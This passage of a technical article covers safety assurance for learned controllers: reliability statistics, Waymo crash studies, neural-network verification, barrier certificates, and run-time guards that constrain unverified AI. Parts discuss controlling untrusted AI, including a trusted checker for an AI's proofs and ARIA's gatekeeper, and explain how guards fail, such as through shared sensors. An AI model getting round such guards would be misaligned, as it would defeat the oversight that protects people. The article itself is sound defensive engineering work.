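(0.9 × 0.92) ÷ (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) = 0.95.

With an initial belief of 90 percent, the engineer therefore needs 415 failure-free tests instead of 1,500. This reduction depends heavily on the initial belief. At 70 percent the engineer needs about 1,160 tests, and at 50 percent about 1,630, which is more than the 3/n rule requires. The Bayesian method can require more tests because it calculates the probability that this particular system is good, while the 3/n rule limits how often a bad system would pass the test.

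The engineer must also believe that the shutdown is better than it needs to be. If the engineer is 90 percent sure only that it meets the target of 2 in 1,000, then in the least favourable case a good system fails at exactly the target rate and a bad one at a rate just above it. No number of tests could distinguish the two, so the guaranteed confidence stays at 90 percent.

A figure like 90 percent might come from a development method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. Starting from no information, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so reaching 90 percent takes eight successes in eight projects. Those projects also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software projects. For a company installing its first learned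 controller, n = 0 and the formula gives 50 percent.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied a version of the method to driving. They argued that earlier estimates of the mileage needed had ignored everything known about a vehicle before its road tests. Prior knowledge can shorten such tests, but not enough to make the aviation target practical to demonstrate. An engineer who is 90 percent sure that a system fails less than once in 10 billion hours would still need about 95,000 years of failure-free operation to be 95 percent sure that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

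### 271 million driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, gives the best-known mileage estimate. It uses an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/t rule, a driverless fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

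Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has now covered almost that distance. In an update dated 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported a total of about 270 million miles. Its detailed data show 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo's researchers took human crash rates from police records and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32 percent that are not reported to the police. The figures below count crashes regardless of fault.

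| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent fewer |

Waymo has had so few serious crashes that the size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more, which implies about 3 crashes against an expected 58. A standard 95 percent interval around a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between 85 and 99 percent if the human figure is exact. A similar calculation for all injury crashes gives 79 to 85 percent. These intervals cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the human benchmark, such as a wrong allowance for unreported crashes.

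Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and they had 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. But they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected, and these crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### An independent count

Waymo did this analysis itself, although it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and released the data. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides an outside check. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Driverless-car companies have had to report even trivial contacts, so they read the description of each incident from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable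 person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of the 736 crashes across all companies met that standard.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 68 percent lower, with an interval from 60 to 75 percent. The rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81 percent lower. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often, but other vehicles ran into the back of them only 40 percent less often, and the interval for that figure includes no difference. This would explain why rear-end crashes stand out in Waymo's own figures. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front by driving cautiously, but it has less control over the driver behind.

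The results also varied by city. In San Francisco, the reduction was only 35 percent. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but that estimate is based on two crashes and is very weak evidence.

The two studies found effects in the same direction and of roughly the same size, but they took much of their data from the same sources, Waymo's crash reports and the mileage that the company publishes voluntarily. IIHS added an independent judgement about which crashes to count. Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

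Both studies also compare Waymo with an average of human drivers that includes drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average doesn't by itself make a vehicle safe. They add that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Empty cars can't explain the whole effect, because Waymo finds a similar reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car. The company also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than even the newest human-driven cars.

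The record is weakest on deaths. IIHS found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in the period it studied. At the human rate in its data, drivers would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have no fatal crashes about a third of the time. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths, and counts them together with serious injuries. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, so a comparison may soon be possible. But reaching Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles won't prove anything by itself, because their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths.

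Still, the record resolves part of the question the RAND policy model left open. A regulator who would admit vehicles that are 10 percent safer than the average driver now has good evidence that Waymo's cars exceed that threshold on surface streets in these cities, at least for injuries.

### What a crash rate leaves out

A car can drive past a stopped school bus many times before it hits a child, and until then the fault adds nothing to the crash rate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, announced an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The school district in Austin had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Waymo updated its software in late 2025,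 but most of the incidents under review happened after the company reported that the update was complete. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, is also investigating.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Judging that reply by the 3/n rule requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars have met since then and whether they passed any illegally. If they have met 3,000 and passed none illegally, the rule puts the failure probability below 1 in 1,000. An absence of citations is weaker evidence than an absence of violations, because the police can issue a citation only if somebody has recorded the violation.

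The cars' behaviour in roadworks has also drawn regulators' attention. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covered a recall earlier in 2026, after cars had driven past signs for closed ramps. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November California barred the company's vehicles from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States. Waymo then filed two more recalls, one for cars that enter closed freeway lanes and one for cars that respond badly to police officers directing traffic. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. The company said that the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so a table of injury crashes would not include them either.

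### New software and new roads

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software. Waymo combines the versions' records because each would be too short for reliable statistics, and notes that recent miles make up most of the total. This fairly measures the service's effect so far, but a passenger rides with only the current version. Suppose one version drives 5 million miles a week for four weeks without a serious crash. Those 20 million miles would support a serious-crash rate below 0.15 per million miles, a limit only a little better than the human rate of 0.21.

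The old record does not fully carry over to an updated system, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do, and that only a long run without failures can give high confidence that a repair has done no damage. They also mention the US Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when a fault in a recent software update caused a large outage.

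Some of the earlier confidence can survive an update. Suppose a company is 95 percent sure that its old controller met the target, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 15 percent, so the company can be at least 85 percent sure that the new controller meets the target. After five such updates with no new evidence, this minimum falls to 45 percent. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (2020), by Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues, develops a more refined version of this argument that also takes account of how the new system performs.

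A record also covers only the conditions in which the system operated. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, so it couldn't have shown much about how the cars handle a closed freeway lane, and the cities it covers get little or no snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Those roads are the taxi service's current operating domain, but the restriction becomes a problem when the company extends the service and cites the old record in support. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, since nobody could measure how much harder the new environment was.

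The same figures will be harder to keep up to date as driverless services grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to remove duplicate reports and read hundreds of descriptions by hand, a method Teoh and colleagues consider unsustainable.

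### The first stage

A company can build an operating record only by exposing people to the system. The first driverless taxis carried passengers or drove near pedestrians before the company had any record of driverless miles.

In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022), Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini examine how a company might start by operating the system on a small scale, then use each period without an accident to justify operating it on a somewhat larger scale. They prove that this common-sense approach is sound under certain conditions, and calculate how much confidence it can provide. The company needs some justified belief in the system's safety from the start, and the early stages must be short enough that an accident during them is unlikely.

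At the reactor, that initial belief can't come from the controller's record. After three months without a failure, an observer with no other information could be 95 percent sure only that the next five days would also be failure-free. In the meantime, the shutdown protects the workers, and the company can test the shutdown's logic on its 1,500 demands before the controller operates any valve.

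## What mathematical proof can show about a learned controller

Thirty failure-free years at the reactor would cover only the situations that arose. For some learned controllers, engineers can instead prove that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Sometimes they can also prove that the controller and the plant together stay within limits. Both kinds of proof are about a mathematical description, so they apply to a real reactor only as far as the description matches it.

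### A network small enough to check by hand

Many neural networks consist of units that take a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z). A unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. Here is a controller with two such units:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5).

Let x be how far the reactor's temperature is above its target, in units of 20 degrees, and let f(x) be the amount of cooling. An engineer wants to know the range of f over all x between 0 and 1.

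The method that takes the least computation bounds each term separately. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but loose, because the first term reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second term is then 0.5 rather than the 0 used in the upper bound.

To find the exact output range, the engineer splits the input range at 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below 0.5, f(x) = x. Above it, f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true output range is therefore 0 to 0.5. The cooling rises with the temperature until the valve is fully open.

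This took only two cases because only one unit changes state within the range. If n units could each be on or off, there would be up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Many combinations are impossible, and good tools rule out large groups of them together, but the computation needed can still grow very quickly with the number of undecided units.

### Looking for a counterexample

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that f(x) never exceeds 0.51. Most tools treat this as a search for an input that breaks the limit, using a method called branch and bound:

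1. Compute cheap bounds on the output over the whole input set.
2. If the bounds respect the limit, that set is finished.
3. Otherwise, look for an actual input that breaks the limit. A single one disproves the property.
4. If the search finds none, split the set in two, or split a unit into its on and off cases, and start again on each part.

The property is proved once every piece is finished, but splitting the inputs can take a long time. Between 0.5 and 1, the separate bounds put the maximum of f at 0.5 + w on a piece of width w, so the engineer needs 50 pieces there. Five inputs with 50 pieces each would make more than 300 million boxes. Better tools keep a formula in x for each unit instead of two numbers. The x then cancels, as it did by hand, and one piece is enough.

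ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, became the standard test case. Researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace its large lookup table. Each network has 300 units in six layers, takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. Their solver treated each unit as an either-or constraint and put off splitting the problem into cases for as long as it could.

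They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" within a specified range of encounters where the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They also found a counterexample to another property. After advising a weak left turn, one network was supposed to repeat that advice or advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far above or below, but for some inputs it did neither. The study also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

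Some of the original checks took days and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

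### How far the tools have come

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions of this kind. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers produced it in two months by having the AI coding assistant Claude Code write the program.

α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 questions about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Difficulty depends on the type of network, how it was trained and how large a set of inputs the proof must cover. One set of test questions uses networks that the organisers' colleagues rewrote to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

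A company can't treat the 94 percent as its chance of verifying a new controller, because the people who proposed questions often removed the easy ones and chose input sets small enough that the tools might succeed. In the transformer questions, each colour value in an image may change by at most 1 part in 255. Another set of questions concerns whether a robot still recognises an object after its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

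Networks trained to be easier to verify are still provably right much less often than they are right in testing. One image classifier that Ladner and colleagues describe is right on 83.5 percent of its test images, but provably right under every change of up to 2 parts in 255 on only 66.0 percent.

The tools also produce errors. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for 1 answer, NeuralSAT for 94 and nnenum for 58. They penalised Agate, a newcomer, for 955, mainly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. These counts combine false verdicts with counterexamples that were missing or failed a check. Only some of these errors would matter for safety, because a false proof could let a dangerous controller into service but a bad counterexample only wastes an engineer's time.

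False proofs are also harder to catch. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner. The results may be correct, but ACT gave ten wrong answers on other questions, and the transformer set contains almost no cases with known counterexamples. A program that answered "proved" every time would have earned the same score on that set. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that separate software can check. Until then, a company that relies on a verifier should probably run a second, independent one.

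### The controller and the plant together

A proof about the network alone can leave out the hazard. Suppose that without cooling, the reactor's excess temperature grows by half every minute, so that

next x = 1.5x − f(x).

If x starts at 1.1, it rises to 1.15 and then 1.225, and the temperature runs away. The cooling stays at 0.5 throughout, as the proof about the network showed it would. To show that the reactor is safe, the engineer has to analyze the closed loop, in which the network's output changes the temperature and the temperature becomes the network's next input.

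One way to prove that a learned controller will keep a system out of unsafe states for a given period is to compute reachable sets, each of which contains every state the system could be in at a given time. A verification tool encloses all the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box, and bounds the network's output over that shape. It then works out where the system could go before the next command and encloses the result in a new shape. It repeats these steps until the end of the period and checks that no shape touches the unsafe region.

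Suppose x starts anywhere between 0 and 0.8, and anything from 1 upwards is unsafe. Bounding the two parts separately puts 1.5x between 0 and 1.2 and the cooling between 0 and 0.5, so the next x could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.2. This raises a false alarm because the calculation ignores that the cooling is strongest when the reactor is hot. If the tool keeps that connection, the highest possible x falls to 0.7 after one minute, 0.55 after two and 0.325 after three. Much of the work on these tools goes into keeping such connections with a reasonable amount of computation.

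In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. The controllers are much smaller than the largest networks above, with at most about 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table gives some of the results.

| Problem | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows | All four tools proved it |
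| Quadrotor | Reaches a target height and stays near it, within 5 seconds | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Airplane | Stays within limits on position and angle for 2 seconds | Three tools found a violation |
| Pole on a cart | Balances after 8 seconds | One tool proved it, for a smaller set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | Obeys a speed limit for 40 seconds | No tool proved it for the full set of starting states |

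In the docking problem, simulations look stable, but the computed reachable set grows until it is too large to be useful. The tools' results have hardly changed since 2025, although one tool is now much faster. The training method made a larger difference in a problem where a robot steers around an obstacle. One tool took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller, trained on single points, and 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. A company that wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training begins.

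### Certificates for all future time

Those problems cover at most 40 seconds, but a reactor runs for months. An engineer can avoid following the system through time by finding a certificate, which is a function of the system's state that meets a few conditions. Proving those conditions guarantees the behaviour for as long as the model holds.

A barrier certificate is a function B that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. It must satisfy

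- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- B(next x) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0.

For the reactor, with x starting between 0 and 0.8 and unsafe from 1 upwards, B(x) = x − 0.9 works. It meets the first two conditions because it is negative for every starting x and positive for every unsafe x. For the third, the highest x with B(x) ≤ 0 is 0.9, and the next x is then 1.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.85, which is below 0.9. The temperature can therefore never reach 1, however long the reactor runs.

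In a plant whose state changes continuously, at a rate g(x, u(x)) under the controller's command u(x), the third condition becomes

∇B(x) · g(x, u(x)) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

B is then always falling at the boundary, so the system can't cross it.

A Lyapunov function proves something stronger, that the system returns to its target. If the target is 0, the function V must satisfy

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region;
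- V(next x) < V(x) for every x in the region except 0.

In continuous time, the second condition is ∇V(x) · g(x, u(x)) < 0. For the reactor, V(x) = x works between 0 and 1. Up to 0.5, the excess temperature halves every minute. Above 0.5, the next value is 1.5x − 0.5, which is smaller than x exactly when x is below 1. The engineer also learns from the proof the point beyond which the controller can't recover.

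For more complicated plants, engineers often train a second network to serve as B or V and then use a verifier to check whether the conditions hold everywhere. The 2026 competition included 80 such questions about the stability of a simulated quadrotor. Two tools settled all of them, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, while no other tool proved any. Another set covered networks meant to serve as safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Six certificates held and six failed, so a trained certificate still has to be verified. Engineers can also use a barrier to correct a controller's commands during operation.

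### What the proof takes for granted

Everything proved about the reactor depends on the figure 1.5. If a new catalyst makes the excess temperature grow by 70 percent a minute instead of 50, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to this reactor. Starting from 0.8, x goes to 0.86, then 0.96, then 1.14, and the reactor runs away.

The engineer can allow for some of this by using the tighter barrier B(x) = x − 0.8. The third condition then holds for any growth factor from 1 up to 1.625, even if the factor varies from minute to minute. Someone still has to establish from measurements that the real factor stays below 1.625, and for how long after each change of catalyst. Applying the proof to the real system therefore still requires experiments and statistics, though measuring a growth factor is usually much easier than waiting for a rare failure.

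Small changes to a model can change whether a tool finds a controller safe. Three of the tools that Sasaki and colleagues compared proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its safe range in time. The fourth modeled the controller as updating its command continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and found a case where the pendulum arrives too late.

People are harder to model than pendulums. In another of the closed-loop problems, a network advises the pilot of an aircraft that is descending towards another about 130 feet below. For a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved that the aircraft stay at least 100 feet apart if the pilot always chooses the middle of the allowed accelerations. The same tools found a violation if the pilot always chooses the worst allowed acceleration. A company could always assume the worst case, but it would then have to reject many controllers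 that work well with real pilots. Neither model covers a pilot who ignores the advice.

In the quadrotor stability questions, the "plant" is a small network trained to imitate a quadrotor. The 68 proofs do not directly apply to the quadrotor's own equations unless someone also bounds that network's error.

The set of starting states matters as much as the model. Suppose a pump fault pushes the reactor's x past 1 once a year. The controller can't recover from there, so the fault places one demand a year on the shutdown, ten times the rate used in the original reactor calculation, even though the proof about states below 1 still holds. A proof can rule out certain causes of a demand, but the demand rate still depends on how often the plant leaves the conditions the proof covers.

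### Pixels and rounding

A temperature limit is easy to write as a formula, but nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the pixel arrays that show a pedestrian, which is why networks are trained to recognize them.

Researchers therefore take an image that a person has labelled and prove instead that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to its pixels. But two photographs of the same pedestrian, taken a second apart, usually differ by far more than 1 part in 255. A collection of such proofs covers only images nearly identical to the chosen ones and leaves out almost everything a camera will see. The tools sometimes fail to produce even these proofs. In 45 questions about traffic signs, the winning tool found a harmful change in 36, and no tool proved any of the signs safe from such changes.

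A cleverer approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one set of verification questions, this network takes an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and generates the image the aircraft's camera would capture. With only these four inputs to consider, the verifier can check the controller over a meaningful range of positions. The result holds for every image the network can generate, but it may not hold when a real camera picks up glare, a parked truck or water on the lens.

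Rounding creates a smaller gap. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the controller's computer rounds after almost every operation. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a limit of 0.3 that is met in exact arithmetic can be exceeded on the computer. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. The 2026 rules remove most of this ambiguity but can't settle cases extremely close to a limit. At least one tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. For the reactor, the simplest remedy is to leave a margin, as the barrier at 0.9 does for a limit of 1.

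### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from small controllers to powerful AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that such a system should come with a model of the world it acts on, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model. In the reactor example, the growth equation is the world model, "x stays below 1" is the specification, and the check on the barrier is the proof. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm.

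The main argument for the proposal is that tests can't cover every situation. The proposal also takes advantage of the fact that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. An AI system that nobody fully trusts could write the proof, and a small, trusted program could check it.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replies that proofs are about symbols, and that for the threats people worry about most, nobody has a world model accurate enough to prove anything useful. For example, no one can write equations for how a new molecule will affect every human body, or measure all the conditions those equations would need. He adds that even with a good proof about a machine, someone must keep inspecting the machine in case a part wears out or an intruder replaces one.

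Supporters can answer that a world model may include uncertainty, as the reactor model does when it allows any growth factor up to 1.625. This answer works well when people know which quantities are uncertain and roughly by how much. It is much weaker for biology or human behaviour, where the danger may come from an effect that nobody put in the model. Dickson's objection seems right about the most ambitious version of the proposal, but many proofs remain possible for controllers in plants where engineers understand the physics.

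Dalrymple led a programme based on similar ideas, funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to limit the risks from other AI agents, with numerical guarantees like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. It also sought teams to try the gatekeeper on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

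The plan has since changed considerably. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership said it had stopped the £18 million selection because it now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Vibecheck's second place the following summer fits that expectation, at least for writing verification software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified products.

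ARIA has also moved the main focus of its applied work to cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program is already a formal object, so a proof can refer to its actual code. A proof about a power grid or a clinical trial would first need a world model, and someone would have to show that the model was accurate enough.

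## How a simpler verified system can limit an AI controller

Verification tools work poorly on large neural networks, and engineers must repeat the verification whenever they retrain the controller. Run-time assurance avoids both problems by leaving the learned controller unverified and putting a simpler, verified guard between it and the machine. The guard checks every command and takes over when a command would lead to danger.

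### Checking a command before the machine obeys it

Suppose an automated cart is driving at 10 metres a second towards a wall 10.5 metres away. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The learned controller issues a command every tenth of a second, and it now proposes to hold the speed. The guard then does three things:

1. Its monitor predicts where the cart would be a tenth of a second later if it obeyed. It would be 9.5 metres from the wall.
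2. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup controller, which here just brakes as hard as possible. The cart would need 10 metres and hit the wall.
3. The guard's decision logic therefore discards the command and hands control to the backup. The cart brakes now and stops half a metre short.

If the simulated braking had ended in a safe stop, the guard would have passed the command through unchanged. The guard accepts a command only if the backup would still work afterwards, so when it rejects one, the backup can still stop the cart from its current position. This requires only that the cart start in a state from which it can stop.

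*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no limit now from states in which the system can also stay within its limits in future. At 9.5 metres the cart hasn't hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the wall. A monitor can detect this by simulating the backup at every step, as above, or by checking the state against a safe region that engineers computed in advance, for example with a barrier certificate. A precomputed region is quick to check but often leaves out some safe states. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, although its errors tend to grow with the length of the predicted path.

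The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Simplex, ASTM F3269 and the process plant

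The Simplex architecture combines an unverified controller, a verified backup and a switch between them. Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described it in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system is running. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex main controller alongside a secondary one, which uses the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

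ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, applies this idea to unmanned aircraft. It allows several recovery functions to back up one untrusted controller, such as functions for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that, like a pilot, deals with the more critical danger first when two arise at once. For example, an aircraft might enter a no-fly zone to avoid a hill. The standard's second edition also makes it possible to use filters that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

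A process plant's safety instrumented system has the same purpose as a Simplex guard, but it ignores the controller's commands. The reactor's shutdown system closes its own valve when the pressure passes a fixed value. A Simplex guard checks the proposed command by using a model to predict its effect, and often acts through the same valves or brakes as the controller. It can intervene earlier and hand control back afterwards, but it has more parts that can be wrong and is less independent of the controller.

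Myklebust and colleagues present a version for the rare case where AI is part of the safety function itself. A supervisory component checks the trained model's output against a safe domain, and can either restrict the output or switch to a backup that does little more than bring the plant to a safe state.

A plant can also use a guard alongside a conventional shutdown. The guard should reduce demands on the shutdown, but if the guard runs in the ordinary control system, IEC's limit of about 0.1 demands a year still applies.

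### A filter on a water tank

A barrier filter adjusts commands gradually. For example, suppose a tank has an area of 2 square metres and a maximum level of 3 metres. The level is 2.6 metres, and water flows out at 0.1 cubic metres a second. A learned controller chooses the inflow, but the level may rise by at most 5% of the remaining gap to the maximum per second.

The gap is 3 − 2.6 = 0.4 metres, so the level may rise by at most

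0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 metres a second.

The level rises at a rate of (inflow − outflow) ÷ area, so the filter requires

(inflow − 0.1) ÷ 2 ≤ 0.02,

which means the inflow can be at most 0.14 cubic metres a second. If the AI requests 0.12, it gets 0.12. If it requests 0.5, it gets 0.14. The cap tightens as the tank fills.

| Level (m) | Gap (m) | Fastest permitted rise (m/s) | Inflow cap (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
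| 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Even if the AI demands the maximum all the time, the gap only shrinks to 0.4 × e^(−0.05t) after t seconds. After a minute, the level is 2.98 metres, and it never passes 3. In general, if h(x) measures how far the state x is from the limit, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the requested one that satisfies

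rate of change of h ≥ −α × h,

where α is 0.05 per second for the tank.

This guarantee depends on the outflow figure. If debris in the drain cuts the outflow to 0.04 without anyone noticing, the filter still allows an inflow of 0.10 at the brim, and the tank overflows. Engineers can design the filter for the lowest credible outflow, but this reduces the tank's usable capacity. If they assume zero outflow, the cap becomes 0.1 times the gap. With the real outflow at 0.1, the AI could then never hold the tank above 2 metres.

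The filter also works only if at least one command is permitted. If the inlet valve could not reduce the flow below 0.12 cubic metres a second, no command would be permitted once the level passed 2.8 metres.

Researchers disagree about how smoothly such filters behave. Hobbs and colleagues consider them smoother than switching to a backup. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that small fluctuations near a limit can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly and wear out valves and motors. Both may be right, depending on α. In the tank example, a centimetre of noise in the level reading moves the cap by only 0.001 cubic metres a second when α is 0.05 per second, but would move it by 0.1 cubic metres a second if α were 5 per second.

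### How often the guard may fail

No real guard works every time. If its failures are independent of the AI's, then

harm rate = rate of unsafe proposals × chance that the monitor or backup fails.

An unsafe proposal here is a command, or an unbroken run of commands, that would end in harm if nothing intervened. Suppose the AI makes one in every 1,000 hours, and the target is one harm in 10 million hours. The guard's chance of failure can then be at most

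(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 ÷ 10,000.

The monitor and the backup have to share this allowance, for example with 1 failure in 20,000 each.

This greatly reduces the testing needed. By the 3/t rule, showing directly that an AI causes less than one harm in 10 million hours takes 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. With the guard, the company needs 3,000 hours (about four months) without an unsafe proposal from the AI, and 30,000 demands on the guard without a failure. A computer can simulate many of those demands, although brakes and valves need physical tests. Each result holds with 95 percent confidence, so the company can be at least 90 percent confident in both together. A guard that fails once in 10,000 demands is also just within the limit that the British nuclear guidelines set for software.

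The equation leaves out harm that the guard itself causes. Rueß and Burton (2022), whose main example in *Safe AI* is automatic emergency braking, point out that braking wrongly can cause severe harm. If a guard brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours and 1 in 10,000 of those stops causes a crash, false alarms alone use up the whole target.

### One gauge for the AI and its guard

If the tank's AI and its filter both read the level from one gauge, and that gauge sticks at 2.6 metres, the tank can fill to the brim even though both programs work as designed. The reading still shows room in the tank, so the AI requests more water and the filter allows 0.14 cubic metres a second. The real level rises by 0.02 metres a second and reaches the brim 20 seconds after passing 2.6 metres.

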